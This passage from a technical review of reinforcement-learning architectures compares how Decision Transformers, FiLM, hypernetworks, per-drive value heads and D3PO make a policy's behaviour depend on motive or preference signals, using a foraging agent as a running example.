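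A small weight can multiply a large value, so it doesn't prove bypass by itself. In this case, the agent's behaviour also suggests bypass. An agent that tracked its target would collect reward more slowly as the return-to-go approached zero. Instead, the return-to-go fell at a nearly constant rate for every target and ended far below zero. A forager with this fault would keep eating at the same pace long after it stopped being hungry.

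The proposed remedy takes the returns out of the common sequence. States and actions first attend to each other. In a second attention step they attend only to returns, so the weights on the returns must add up to 1 and no state can crowd them out. If $x$ is a state or action token and $z$ is the result of this second step, the network computes

$$x + (1+\lambda)\odot z$$

where $\lambda$ is a list of scales that it learns to compute from $x$ and $z$. The other new component is adaptive layer normalization, which normalizes each token and then scales and shifts it by amounts computed from the return at the same time step. This is FiLM placed directly after normalization, and the network applies it after every attention and feed-forward step.

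The redesign stops the motive signals from competing with the states, but the policy can still bypass them. Setting every $\lambda$ to −1 removes $z$, and constant scales and shifts remove the influence of the other component.

To test it, the researchers chose seven target returns, evenly spaced across most of the range in the training data, and measured the average gap between the target and the return the agent achieved. Compared with the Decision Transformer, the new design reduced this error by 44.6% on locomotion tasks in the MuJoCo physics simulator and by 65.5% on four Atari games. Without one of those games, Qbert, the Atari reduction is about 49%. The paper's introduction gives reductions of 54.9% for MuJoCo and 34.4% for Atari, but these look like the shares of the error that remained, and the results for individual tasks support the 44.6% and 65.5% figures.

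The errors are on a scale where the lowest target is 0 and the highest is 100. An agent that ignored the target and always finished in the middle would have an average error of about 29. In one ant dataset, the Decision Transformer did only a little better than that, with an error of 23.2, while the new design's error was 3.5. In a dataset for the half-cheetah, another simulated robot, the new design's error was only slightly lower than the Decision Transformer's, at 36.3 compared with 36.9. The researchers attribute the difficulty there to training data whose returns cluster in a narrow range.

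### One late injection

In *Decoupling Return-to-Go for Efficient Decision Transformer*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that a Decision Transformer needs only the latest return-to-go. The difference between two successive returns-to-go is a reward the agent has already received, and under the standard assumptions past rewards add nothing useful to the record of observations and actions. Their transformer therefore processes only observations and actions. The latest return-to-go enters at a single point, through adaptive layer normalization just before the small network that outputs the action.

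Across nine locomotion datasets, the average score rose from 75.0 to 82.6. The largest gain was on a one-legged hopping robot, from 68.3 to 99.4. Wang and colleagues also tried keeping the return in the attention sequence while hiding all but its latest value. That version averaged 75.3, so removing the redundant tokens helped little unless the return also entered through the scales and shifts. A more elaborate generator for the scales and shifts scored only 90.3 on the hopper. In the puzzle game 2048, all three designs scored 0.93.

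These measure how well the agent performs, and the comparison doesn't test a range of target values. The results are consistent with stronger dependence on the return but don't establish it.

Because the signal enters late, the transformer extracts the same features from the same history whatever the target is, and the signal can only change how the last stage uses them. For a drive such as thirst, that may be enough if the forager already sees both food and water, but a forager that has to search a cluttered scene for a faint sign of water might need its thirst to influence perception earlier.

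### Routing by a fixed formula

Evidence on gating is thinner. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PCHC*, studied a humanoid robot with two competing objectives, such as saving energy and withstanding pushes while it gets up from a fall. Its policy contains five small networks, called experts, and blends their outputs. In an ordinary mixture of experts, a trainable gate sets the blend, and training can make that gate constant. PCHC computes the blend from the preference weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ with a fixed formula. The experts sit at evenly spaced positions $x$ from 0 to 1, and each one's share is proportional to

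$$x^{\alpha-1}(1-x)^{\beta-1}, \qquad \alpha = \alpha_0 + s\lambda_1, \quad \beta = \beta_0 + s\lambda_2$$

where $\alpha_0$, $\beta_0$ and $s$ are constants. With $\alpha_0 = \beta_0 = 1$ and $s = 4$, chosen here for illustration, equal preferences give the middle expert 47% of the blend and its two neighbours 26% each. Putting all the weight on the first objective gives 72% to the expert at $x = 1$ and 23% to the next one.

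As with the forager's fixed rule, training can't disconnect this routing, but it could still make the five experts alike. The preference reaches the policy by concatenation as well as through the formula.

Li and colleagues compared the formula with a trainable gate by hypervolume. The formula scored higher on getting up (313.78 against 306.02) and on walking (0.20 against 0.14). They report no repeated runs or error bars, and the difference on getting up is only 2.5%.

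As in de las Heras Molins and colleagues' games, a higher hypervolume doesn't mean that a policy depends more on its preferences. Suppose a policy scores (3, 1) on two objectives when the user favours the first and (1, 3) when the user favours the second. Measured from (0, 0), its hypervolume is $3 + 3 - 1 = 5$. A policy that had the preferences backwards would produce the same two results and so the same hypervolume. A policy that ignored the preference and always scored (2.5, 2.5) would have a higher hypervolume, 6.25.

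A sweep is more informative, and Li and colleagues ran one for PCHC. As the preference moved in five steps from saving energy to withstanding pushes, the average energy rose at every step, from 463 to 666 joules, and so did the share of strong pushes the robot survived, from 62% to 97%. This is a clear response to the signal, but there is no matching sweep for the trainable gate, which may have responded just as well.

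### Multiplication, a separate path or repetition?

Adding FiLM to the ALOHA robot's policy multiplied image features by values computed from the instruction, gave the instruction a path where it didn't compete with image tokens, and injected the instruction into every block. Removing FiLM removed all three changes, so the fall to 33% can't show which of them mattered.

The component tests in *Return-Aligned Decision Transformer* partly separate them. The table averages the results over four MuJoCo tasks and four Atari games, with the Decision Transformer's error set to 1 in each.

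| Version | MuJoCo | Atari |
|---|---|---|
| Separate attention path, no learned rescaling | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| Separate attention path with rescaling | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Adaptive layer normalization only | 0.41 | 0.68 |
| Both components | 0.32 | 0.44 |

A separate path helped by itself, though not much on MuJoCo. Adding the learned scales helped further in both settings. This is the best evidence here for multiplication, but it isn't conclusive, because the scales also add parameters and adaptive normalization shifts features as well as scaling them. No version used shifts alone. Perez and colleagues' image question-answering network did almost as well when trained with only shifts, so some of the benefit attributed to multiplication may come from the separate path.

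The evidence is weakest for injecting the signal more than once. Wang and colleagues injected the return once and improved on the Decision Transformer's scores, and the drone policies responded to their thrust limit with a single FiLM layer or none. A signal that is a single number may not need more than one injection. Written instructions might, but none of these studies varied the number of injections and measured the policy's response.

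I think the separate path matters most. The two clear failures of concatenation, in the ALOHA robot and the Decision Transformer, happened when the signal had to compete for attention with many other tokens. When a small network received the signal as one extra number in a short list of measurements, concatenation worked about as well as FiLM. A properly scaled hunger input may therefore be enough for a forager with a small network, but if the same drive were one token in a large transformer, I would give it its own path. I am inferring this from results with returns, instructions and thrust limits. A direct test would compare shifts, scales and both, at one layer and at many, with equal parameter counts and a sweep of the drive.

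*MoMo* (Syed, Parimi and Williams, 2026) comes closest to such a test, because it varies the signal across its range both for its own design and for versions that simply append the signal. The system plans routes between a start and a goal, and a risk preference from 0 to 1 sets how much risk the route may take. FiLM applies this preference at every layer of the encoder. The rank correlation between the preference and the risk of the planned route was 0.99 in a simple two-dimensional environment and 0.82 for a simulated quadruped.

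Appending the preference gave mixed results. The plans responded in roughly the right direction but erratically with the same kind of learned representation, and hardly responded in most environments with a simple linear one. On the quadruped, one appended version had a higher correlation than MoMo (0.87), but its plans fitted the recorded routes much worse.

MoMo also uses the preference to generate part of the weight matrix that predicts how a route will continue, which makes it partly a hypernetwork. Syed and colleagues changed FiLM and the generated weights together in these comparisons, so the steadier response could come from either one or from their combination.

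## Do hypernetworks tie behaviour to the signal more tightly?

Hypernetworks have a better record than concatenation when the signal takes values that were absent from training. It is unclear whether they also make a policy less likely to ignore its signal. Most comparisons report only return, and in most of them concatenation didn't lead the policy to ignore its signal. The signals tested also describe the agent's body and surroundings, such as a robot's weight or a jammed rudder, rather than its motives.

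### Inside the Decision Adapter

The most detailed comparison comes from Beukman and colleagues, whose Decision Adapter generates weights for only a small part of the policy. It works as follows:

1. The first layers of the policy turn the state into a list of 256 features, $x$.
2. A hypernetwork $H$ receives the context $c$ and outputs the weights $\theta = H(c)$ of a small network, the adapter $A$.
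3. The adapter compresses the 256 features to 32 and expands them back to 256, which gives $A(x \mid \theta)$.
4. A skip connection adds the result to the original features, giving $x + A(x \mid \theta)$.
5. The final layer turns this sum into an action.

The critic has its own adapter. Each adapter has about 16,700 weights and biases, and a hypernetwork that output them all at once would need around 1.7 million parameters. Beukman and colleagues instead reused one small network to generate the weights in pieces, which took about 16,000 parameters and worked slightly better.

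The skip connection lets the policy bypass the conditioning, as in Benad and colleagues' adapter. Removing it made little difference to return, so a designer worried about bypass could leave it out. The hypernetwork could still generate the same weights for every signal, however.

Beukman and colleagues describe two other ways to generate the weights. Beck and colleagues (2022) use a recurrent network to identify the task, then generate the policy's weights from the result. Sarafian, Keynan and Kraus (2021) generate the weights from the state and pass the context through the resulting network. If that network were a single linear layer, its output for state $s$ and context $m$ would be $W(s)\,m + b(s)$. The first term alone would be close to the score $m \cdot G(s)$ that rules out bypass at the fork, but with $b(s)$ added, the state alone can determine the decision.

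### Better at unfamiliar values

Beukman and colleagues compared the adapter with concatenation, a context-blind policy, cGate (a form of multiplicative gating) and FLAP (which generates only the final linear layer). All five methods used the same learning algorithm, 16 random seeds and roughly equal numbers of trainable parameters.

The designs differed most clearly on the "ODE" (ordinary differential equation) task, in which the agent must keep a number near zero and can score at most 200. The agents trained on four context values from −5 to 5 and were tested on values from −10 to 10. The adapter averaged about 190, more than the other designs. With a two-dimensional context, it averaged about 160 and concatenation came second. FLAP and cGate scored almost perfectly on the 16 combinations they had trained on but did poorly overall. At the far ends of the test range, the adapter scored 50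 to 150 points more than concatenation.

A context-blind policy fails at this task, and every design that received the context did well on the training values, so they had all learned to use it rather than bypass it. They differed in how well they generalised to new values.

Another control kept the adapter in the same position but replaced its generated weights with ordinary ones and appended the context to its input. This version did much worse, so generating the weights seems to matter, and the adapter's advantage doesn't come merely from adding a module late in the network.

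In CartPole, where the context was the length of the pole, concatenation, cGate and the adapter all came close to the maximum reward, so even in this study hypernetworks don't help everywhere.

### A test that a blind policy would pass

The adapter's most striking result came when Beukman and colleagues added irrelevant variables to the context. In CartPole, they set these distractors to 1 throughout training and to 0 in the test. Concatenation and cGate deteriorated sharply as the number of distractors grew, while the adapter stayed fairly stable. The adapter did better with 100 distractors than concatenation did with 20. Results were similar in Ant, where a simulated four-legged robot has to walk with different body masses.

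An input that always equals 1 acts as part of a unit's bias. If 100 such inputs each have a weight of 0.02, switching them all to 0 lowers the unit's total input by 2, which can change its behaviour completely. The concatenated policy failed because it depended on inputs it should have ignored.

The opposite fault is bypass, where a policy ignores its entire context. Such a policy would pass the distractor test perfectly, and it could also earn a good reward in CartPole, where the blind policy eventually did about as well as the others. We therefore can't tell from the adapter's stability in CartPole whether it uses the pole's length properly or ignores it. Ant is a better setting for the test because a blind policy can't handle light and heavy bodies equally well.

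The advantage also depends on how the distractors change between training and test. The designs hardly differed when the distractors varied around 1 in both training and test. When they varied around 0 in both, 100 distractors still reduced the performance of concatenation and cGate in CartPole, and some of the adapter's training runs also went badly. The distractor result would be relevant to a forager whose drives shared an input list with readings that might shift after deployment, such as battery temperature.

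In an experiment more relevant to causal dependence, Beukman and colleagues added random noise to the context inputs of trained CartPole policies while leaving the real pole unchanged. No other comparison in this section changed the relevant signal alone. Reward fell for both concatenation and the adapter, so the behaviour of both depended on their context inputs. The adapter lost less reward, and it outperformed the blind policy until the noise had a standard deviation equivalent to about 3 metres of pole length (the longest pole in training was 6 metres).

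A smaller loss of reward could mean that the adapter used the signal more sensibly or that it used it less. The noise also affected four context inputs that had stayed constant in training, so the concatenation model may have lost reward by reacting to those. Changing only the pole-length input and recording the actions would distinguish these explanations.

### A signal that changes in flight

The contexts in these experiments stayed fixed for a whole episode, whereas a drive changes as the agent acts. In *Learning Families of Fixed-Wing Aircraft Control Policies with Hypernetwork-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Marquis and Farhood (2026) tested a signal that changes more like a drive. Their simulated aircraft had to follow a path even if its rudder or one of its ailerons jammed. The policy received six numbers encoding which surface had jammed and at what angle. A jammed surface stayed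 at one angle during training, but in a "flutter" test the angle changed every 0.2 to 1 second for up to 10 seconds.

They compared a plain network, which received the six numbers by concatenation, with FiLM and with a restricted hypernetwork. The restricted version changes a weight matrix $W$ by adding a limited number $R$ of adjustments:

$$W(m) = W + \sum_{k=1}^{R} r_k(m)\,u_k v_k^{\top}$$

Once training ends, the lists $u_k$ and $v_k$ are fixed, and the signal only determines how much of each adjustment to add. $R$ is called the rank. The table gives the average distance from the path, in metres, when the rudder failed. The critic either received the signal as an ordinary input or had the same kind of modulation as the policy.

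| Policy | Critic | Steady jam | Flutter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concatenation | ordinary input | 4.29 | 30.50 |
| FiLM | ordinary input | 5.33 | 15.72 |
| FiLM | modulated | 2.56 | 7.69 |
| Rank 16 | ordinary input | 4.34 | 11.75 |
| Rank 16 | modulated | 10.40 | 18.53 |
| Rank 64 | ordinary input | 3.52 | 7.47 |

Every modulated policy in the table beat concatenation under flutter. In the worst flutter episode, the plain network strayed 160 metres from the path, compared with 27 metres for the better FiLM policy. Under steady jams, the choice of critic mattered at least as much as the choice of policy. Modulating the critic halved FiLM's error but more than doubled the error of the rank-16 design.

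The evidence is weaker than these gaps suggest. Marquis and Farhood report only the best policy of each kind, and the modulated designs had 1.4 to 2.4 times as many parameters as the plain network. FiLM also did about as well as the restricted hypernetwork, so the results support modulation in general more than weight generation.

The experiments measured only path error, and the signal always changed together with the real rudder, so the plain network may have either ignored the changing signal or overreacted to it. Sending a false flutter signal to a healthy aircraft would distinguish the two, because a policy that ignored the signal would keep flying normally. Until that is tested, it would be sensible to train any policy with a drive input on drives that rise and fall within an episode.

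### Hypernetworks that reward can't change

Benad and colleagues train their hypernetwork using only the task of predicting the environment's dynamics, so reward can't change it. The agent infers its context and summarizes it in eight numbers, which the hypernetwork turns into adapter weights. The policy, the critic and the prediction model all share these weights.

The experiments used ten random seeds on tasks that vary physical properties such as gravity and mass. In some tasks, one policy can handle every context. In others, the controls may be reversed or swapped, so different contexts require different actions. The table gives average scores, scaled so that 1 is roughly the best possible return.

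| Design | Context | One policy can suffice | Different actions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind policy | none | 0.71 | 0.41 |
| Concatenation | given | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Decision Adapter | given | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Concatenation | inferred | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Shared hypernetwork | inferred | 0.76 | 0.80 |

When different actions were needed, concatenating the true context raised the score from 0.41 to 0.74, and the Decision Adapter added only another 0.03. Most of the benefit came from having the signal at all, and the hypernetworks improved on policies that already used it.

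Benad and colleagues also compared the shared hypernetwork with a version in which the policy, critic and prediction model each had their own, which allowed reward to train the policy's hypernetwork. They measured how strongly the policy's training loss would respond to a small change in the inferred context. The response was much weaker with separate hypernetworks, which they interpret as weaker use of the context. If they are right, training with reward may make a hypernetwork rely less on its signal.

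Another possible explanation is that the shared hypernetwork had more room for improvement. Training tends to reduce the gradients of the weights it can adjust, and reward could adjust the separate hypernetwork but not the shared one. A more direct test would sweep the inferred context while holding the state fixed, but these results don't include one.

Keeping reward out of the hypernetwork's training also suits drives poorly. Hunger changes what the forager should do, but usually not where a step to the left takes it. A hypernetwork trained only to predict the next position could therefore generate the same weights at every hunger level without increasing its error. Excluding reward, which is meant to keep the signal connected, would then cause bypass. Benad and colleagues acknowledge that their approach may work less well when the context changes rewards, and suggest adding a second hypernetwork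 for such cases.

Return is a poor measure of responsiveness. With the shared hypernetwork, the eight-number summary contained less information about the true context than with concatenation, yet returns were higher. In a simple task with a moving mass, the summary distinguished normal from reversed controls but blurred differences in mass, which mattered less. A forager could similarly keep track of which need is greater but not how urgent it is, and its return might rise even as its behaviour varied less across a sweep of the motive signal.

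### When the more flexible design did worse

*PC3D* (Akman and Kucharski, 2026) trained teams whose size varied between episodes. Each agent estimated the team's situation from its own history, and this estimate served as the signal. The main design used FiLM to modulate the features before the output layer, while an alternative used a hypernetwork to adjust the output layer itself. In both designs, a learned gate between 0 and 1 set how strongly the estimate acted. With one linear output layer, the hypernetwork can again represent everything that FiLM can, and more.

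The hypernetwork still didn't do better than FiLM overall. In a foraging game, FiLM scored 7.91 against the hypernetwork's 6.73 on team sizes from training, and 8.98 against 8.54 on larger teams. In a task where agents spread out to cover landmarks, the hypernetwork was slightly ahead on familiar team sizes (−39.6 against −39.9) and FiLM was slightly ahead on larger ones (−79.2 against −80.6). With five seeds per design, none of these gaps is conclusive. Akman and Kucharski suspect that the hypernetwork learned adjustments too specific to particular team sizes. They measured only return in this comparison, so they could have missed a difference in responsiveness.

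As a useful precaution, they limit the gate's input, using a range of −3 to 2 in two of the three benchmarks. With an ordinary sigmoid, that range would keep the gate between 0.05 and 0.88, so training couldn't close it completely. The estimate behind the gate could still become constant. When they trained separate agents with the gate held shut, returns fell in all three benchmarks. This shows that the pathway helps agents learn, but not that a trained agent still needs it.

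### Initialization and stability

Hypernetworks need more careful initialization than ordinary networks. A layer with 256 inputs keeps its outputs about as large as its inputs if its weights have a variance of 1/256. Standard initialization gives ordinary weights this variance, but in a hypernetwork it sets the variance of the hypernetwork's own weights rather than the weights it generates. If the features in the hypernetwork's last hidden layer are of about unit size, the generated weights will have a variance near 1, and the policy layer's outputs will be about 16 times too large.

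Marquis and Farhood avoid this by starting close to an ordinary network. They compute each FiLM scale as $1 + 0.1p$ and each shift as $0.1p$, where $p$ is the hypernetwork's output, and they divide the output of the low-rank version by its rank. But a policy that starts this way also starts close to bypass, because the signal initially has little effect. The FiLM generators in Kim and colleagues' two-armed robot also started near zero, and the robot still learned to follow its instructions. So a small initial effect does not stop a policy from learning to use the signal when the task clearly requires it. But if a visible cue already predicts the right action, training may do little to increase the signal's effect.

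Even with this precaution, results were erratic. Ranks 32 and 64 did well under flutter, but rank 48 produced peak errors above 150 metres. Benad and colleagues found a more systematic failure when they let the policy's reward gradients change the shared hypernetwork. Returns fell to nearly zero in the tasks with incompatible contexts, while similar gradients had only a modest effect in the version that used concatenation.

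In the aircraft study, an upper bound on how strongly the hypernetwork's output responds to the signal fell from 28.4 at rank 8 to 3.7 at rank 64, while the average flutter error fell from 20.8 to 7.5 metres. Marquis and Farhood therefore propose limiting this sensitivity during training. That may make flight smoother, but too tight a limit on a hunger signal would make the policy respond too weakly to hunger. A designer who adds such a limit should repeat the sweep afterwards.

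### Costs, scaling and narrow training

The Decision Adapter took longer to train than the other designs over the same number of steps and with a similar number of parameters. Beukman and colleagues suggest generating the weights once per episode, since their context doesn't change within an episode. A drive changes at nearly every step, so a forager would have to keep generating new weights or update its drive input less often.

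Modulation can add little to training time when simulation takes up most of it. In the aircraft study, a training iteration took 24 seconds with concatenation and between 24 and 34 seconds with the modulated designs. Generating every weight of the policy and critic would have required about 434,000 parameters, compared with fewer than 35,000 for FiLM or the low-rank versions.

Badly scaled signals harm both concatenation and hypernetworks. When context values in a CartPole test reached 100 times their training level, concatenation failed to generalize at all and the adapter did worse than the blind policy. Both improved greatly when Beukman and colleagues divided the context by a larger constant. Scaling errors of a factor of two or three did little harm. A hunger level between 0 and 1 is easy to scale, but one that rises without limit during starvation could cause trouble.

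Training on too narrow a range of contexts can also make an adapter generalize poorly. In the two-dimensional ODE task, Beukman and colleagues trained an adapter only on contexts whose values were −1, 0 or 1. It generalized well at first, but its performance outside that range declined as training continued. Similarly, a forager trained where food is plentiful would experience only mild hunger, so its training would not test the weights its hypernetwork generates for severe hunger.

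## What do separate value heads per drive add?

The designs compared so far pass the motive signal into the policy network, where training determines how much it affects behaviour. Separate value heads, each predicting future reward for one drive, let the designer set part of that influence. The agent can multiply each head's predictions by the current level of its drive, add the results and take the action with the highest total, which brings the drives into every choice. Alternatively, the heads can belong to a critic that trains a separate policy network, but that network's choices can still be independent of the drives.

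### Acting on the heads

Suppose the forager at the fork has learned these predictions of how much food and water each turn will bring:

| Head | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Water | 0.2 | 0.9 |

The food head has weight $h$ and the water head has weight $1-h$. The total for turning left is $1.0h + 0.2(1-h) = 0.2 + 0.8h$, and the total for turning right is $0.1h + 0.9(1-h) = 0.9 - 0.8h$. The forager goes left when $h$ is above 0.4375 and right when it is below. The switch point is below 0.5 because the two turns differ more in food value (0.9) than in water value (0.7).

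Training can't remove the drives' weights on the value heads, because those weights are not learned. The design also resists interference from visible cues that duplicate a drive. Suppose thirst usually comes with glare. The water head has to predict how much water a right turn brings, and glare doesn't help with that prediction. Thirst then multiplies the prediction, so the two don't compete.

Separate value heads can still learn the wrong values. A food head trained only with food on the left may predict food after any left turn. If the food and water were then swapped, it would send a hungry forager to the water.

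### How the drives can still lose their effect

The difference between the two totals is

$$h\,\Delta_F + (1-h)\,\Delta_W$$

where $\Delta_F$ is the food head's value for left minus its value for right, and $\Delta_W$ is the same difference for the water head. In the table, these are 0.9 and −0.7. The choice can flip only if they have opposite signs.

As we saw earlier, if the heads make identical predictions, the drives become a common factor that can't change the best action. The same is true if their predictions are proportional. If the water head's values were half the food head's, 0.5 for left and 0.05 for right, the forager would go left at every level of hunger. With only two actions, the drives can't change the choice as long as both heads rate left above right, even if their values aren't proportional.

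Agreement between the food and water heads is correct if food and water are both on the left. It becomes bypass if the heads learned in a place where the two always occurred together and the forager then moves to a place where they don't. When food and water are apart in training, heads that agree predict badly, and correcting their prediction errors makes them diverge. A policy that receives its drives by concatenation has no comparable pressure to treat them differently.

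Units can also make one drive dominate another. If the designer measures food in units a tenth as large, every value from the food head grows tenfold, and the switch point moves from $h = 0.4375$ to $0.7/9.7 \approx 0.07$. The forager would then pass up water until thirst had 93% of the weight.

A subtler problem arises when each drive has its own Q-network. In standard deep Q-learning, the target for a prediction includes the best value available at the next step, so each network's predictions are correct only if its own drive controls the agent from then on. Suppose the forager can also wait at the fork, and each resource is worth 1 to its own network and 0 to the other. The food network's value for waiting is $\gamma$, which is correct only if the forager turns left next. The water network's value is also $\gamma$, but that requires a right turn. Waiting therefore scores $\gamma h + \gamma(1-h)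 = \gamma$, while left scores $h$ and right scores $1-h$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the forager stands still at every hunger level between 0.01 and 0.99.

One remedy is to train each head on the action the whole agent would take next. At $h = 0.6$, that is a left turn, so the food head's value for waiting is 0.99 and the water head's is 0. The weighted total for waiting is then 0.594, just below the 0.6 for turning left at once. But the next action depends on the drives, so heads trained this way need the drives as inputs to predict accurately.

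### One network for each of four drives

Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022), in *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, built an agent with a separate Q-network for each of four drives. It moved around a grid with a different resource concentrated in each corner. Its four internal levels started at 0.5, fell by 0.004 per step and had set points of 5. The agent had a single life of 30,000 steps to learn. The researchers compared it with an agent that had one larger network and a single reward based on all four drives. Each agent had about 1.09 million trainable parameters.

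The four-network agent adds up the Q-values unweighted, so no drive level scales a network's output. Each network receives all four drive levels as inputs, concatenated with a view of the nearby resources, and its output could in principle be independent of the levels.

The reward discourages a network from ignoring its own resource level, because it would then predict rewards badly. With the settings that Dulberg and colleagues chose, each drive is the square of the resource's distance from its set point. Gaining 0.1 of a resource therefore gives a reward of 0.89 when its level is 0.5, but only 0.09 when its level is 4.5, and −0.01 when it is already at the set point of 5. More urgent needs produce larger predictions, which influence the choice of action.

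The single-network agent needed a long initial period of random moves to do well, while the four-network agent did at least as well with almost none. Dulberg and colleagues suggest that pursuing one drive provides exploration for the others, so that while hunger steers the agent toward food, the water network learns about places it would not have chosen. The discount factor was 0.5, which worked best for the single network. With that discount factor, waiting at the fork would never be valued above both turns, so the experiment may have avoided the standstill described above.

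Halfway through, the researchers fixed one internal level at 20, far above any value the networks had received. The four-network agent kept the other three levels near their set points, while the single-network agent lost control of them and did not clearly recover. All four networks received the fixed value too, so the four-network agent wasn't simply shielded from it.

The reward formula probably explains part of the difference. The single agent's drive is the square root of the summed fourth powers of the deviations, and the level fixed at 20 alone contributes $15^4 = 50{,}625$ to that sum. If the other three levels are each one unit off, correcting one of them gives the single agent a reward of 0.32 when the fourth level is at its set point, but only 0.002 when it is stuck at 20. In the four-network agent, the same correction gives the responsible network a reward of 1 in both cases.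 Separate rewards kept one extreme deviation from nearly eliminating the reward for correcting the others, which would matter for any forager close to starvation. A single network trained on a plain sum of the four rewards might have had the same protection, but Dulberg and colleagues did not test one.

The journal version, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), extends the comparison to more environments. Agents with a subagent for each need adapted better to changing environments and kept their levels stable as the number of needs grew. These results measure how well the agents met their needs. They make it plausible that separate networks preserve each drive's influence, but a direct test would change one drive input alone and record the next action.

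### Heads that only train the policy

An agent with four possible moves can compare their totals. A simulated humanoid with 17 continuously adjustable joint torques has too many possible actions to score one by one, so such agents usually have a policy network that outputs an action directly. The value heads are then part of the critic, where they help compute an advantage $A_i$ for each objective $i$. This advantage measures how much better an action turned out than the critic expected. The training procedure multiplies each advantage by its preference weight $w_i$, adds the results, and makes actions with a positive total more likely.

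The weights are still fixed multipliers, but they now multiply a training signal instead of a choice. The critic plays no part in choosing actions once training ends. De las Heras Molins and colleagues trained a multi-objective agent with a critic output for every objective, and one of its weights in Snake still had the opposite of its intended effect. Their control agent without a weight input is the extreme case, since it has separate critic outputs but its policy can't respond to the weights at all.

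In theory, separate value heads shouldn't change what the policy learns. Expected rewards are additive, so with exact critics, the weighted sum of the advantages would equal the advantage computed from the weighted sum of the rewards. Any benefit must come from how the critics err, how the algorithm rescales each objective, or how it transforms the advantages before adding them.

### Clipping each objective separately

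That last possibility is the idea behind D3PO, which Ambadkar, Panda and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, built on the PPO algorithm. PPO limits how far each round of training can move the policy. Let $\rho$ be the probability of an action under the updated policy divided by its probability before the update. For each objective, PPO's clipped score is

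$$L_i = \mathbb{E}\Big[\min\big(\rho A_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,A_i\big)\Big]$$

with $\epsilon = 0.2$. Once a good action has become more than 20% likelier, the score stops rising and the push disappears. Most earlier methods add the objectives first and clip the total. D3PO clips each objective separately and then computes $\sum_i w_i L_i$, which Ambadkar and colleagues call late-stage weighting.

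They give an example that fits the fork, in which hunger and thirst have equal weight and turning left has an advantage of +1 for food and −0.9 for water. The weighted total is $0.5 - 0.45 = +0.05$. Suppose the probability of turning left has already risen by more than 20%, the clipping limit. If the algorithm adds the advantages before clipping, the gradient is zero because the total is positive and the probability is already over the limit. If it clips each term before adding, only the food term's gradient vanishes. The water term still pushes the probability of turning left back down, with a strength of 0.45.

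Ambadkar and colleagues describe this as preserving a valid learning signal, which is debatable because turning left is still slightly better on balance, but the remaining push is away from it. Perhaps a better description is that it returns the policy to the permitted range when objectives disagree. Ambadkar and colleagues also prove that the order makes no difference while $\rho$ stays within the range, or when all the advantages have the same sign.

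In continuous control tasks, the gradients of different objectives pointed in opposing directions in 36 to 53% of training steps, and more often as the policies improved. Ambadkar and colleagues also report that adding the advantages before clipping cancels up to about 65% of their combined size. This figure overstates the benefit of D3PO, since the same cancellation happens in D3PO whenever clipping is inactive. Some cancellation is also correct, because an action that helps one need as much as it harms another should be neither encouraged nor discouraged when the two matter equally.

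### A penalty for ignoring the signal

The other part of D3PO bears more directly on bypass. During training, the algorithm takes the current preference $w$, adds a little noise to get a nearby preference $w'$, and compares what the policy would do under each in the same state $s$:

$$L_{\text{div}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(D_{\text{KL}}(\pi(\cdot\mid s,w)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid s,w')) - \alpha\,\|w-w'\|_1\big)^2\Big]$$

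$D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. $\|w-w'\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of weights. The full training loss is $-\sum_i w_i L_i + \lambda L_{\text{div}}$, plus an optional term for randomness. The main experiments use $\alpha = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.01$.

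Hunger and thirst weights of (0.8, 0.2) and (0.7, 0.3) are 0.2 apart. A forager that turns left half the time under both has a divergence of 0 and a penalty of $0.2^2 = 0.04$. If it turns left 80% of the time under the first weights and 50% under the second, the divergence is $0.8\ln 1.6 + 0.2\ln 0.4 \approx 0.19$, and the penalty is close to 0.

Because only the signal changes while the state stays the same, the term penalizes a policy that does not causally depend on the signal, even when a visible cue perfectly predicts the right action. In that case, ignoring the drive may lose almost no reward, so little opposes even a weak penalty.

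The penalty doesn't specify the direction of the response. A forager that turned left only 20% of the time when hungrier would have the same divergence of 0.19. The policy has to learn the direction from the reward, which it can do only if training includes situations where the cue and the drive disagree. The penalty also encourages the policy to respond to the drive where its behaviour shouldn't change, such as at a fork with no water. Ambadkar and colleagues expect the reward to outweigh the penalty in such situations. At $\lambda = 0.01$, a penalty of 0.04 adds only 0.0004 to the loss, so they are probably right whenever the wrong choice substantially reduces the reward.

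### Which part of D3PO helps?

The table shows hypervolume, in units of 100,000, for versions of D3PO after 1.5 million steps with five random seeds. Each robot has two objectives: speed and energy use for the humanoid, speed and jump height for the hopper, and speed in two directions for the ant.

| Version | Humanoid | Hopper | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full D3PO | 3.76 | 1.30 | 1.91 |
| No diversity penalty | 2.32 | 1.22 | 1.86 |
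| Objectives rescaled, then added before clipping | 2.67 | 1.25 | 1.60 |
| Objectives added before clipping | 1.50 | 1.23 | 1.53 |

Rescaling each objective and clipping each one separately both matter a great deal on the humanoid and much less elsewhere. On the humanoid, rescaling raised hypervolume by 1.17 and separate clipping added another 1.09, so rescaling, the simpler step, contributed slightly more. Ambadkar and colleagues nevertheless credit separate clipping with most of the benefit of late weighting.

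Hypervolume varied little with the size of the penalty, staying between 3.72 and 3.76 for $\lambda$ from 0.01 to 1. It varied more with the target $\alpha$, and was 3.20 at $\alpha = 10$ and 2.50 at $\alpha = 0$. Setting $\alpha$ to 0 makes the term penalize any response to the preference.

Without the penalty, the humanoid's results also shrank to a single best trade-off. This suggests bypass but doesn't prove it. Researchers discard any outcome that another outcome beats on every objective, so a policy that responded to its preference weights in harmful ways could also end up with one trade-off. The version that added objectives before clipping kept the diversity penalty and still produced only one. Its actions may have varied with the preference without producing useful alternatives.

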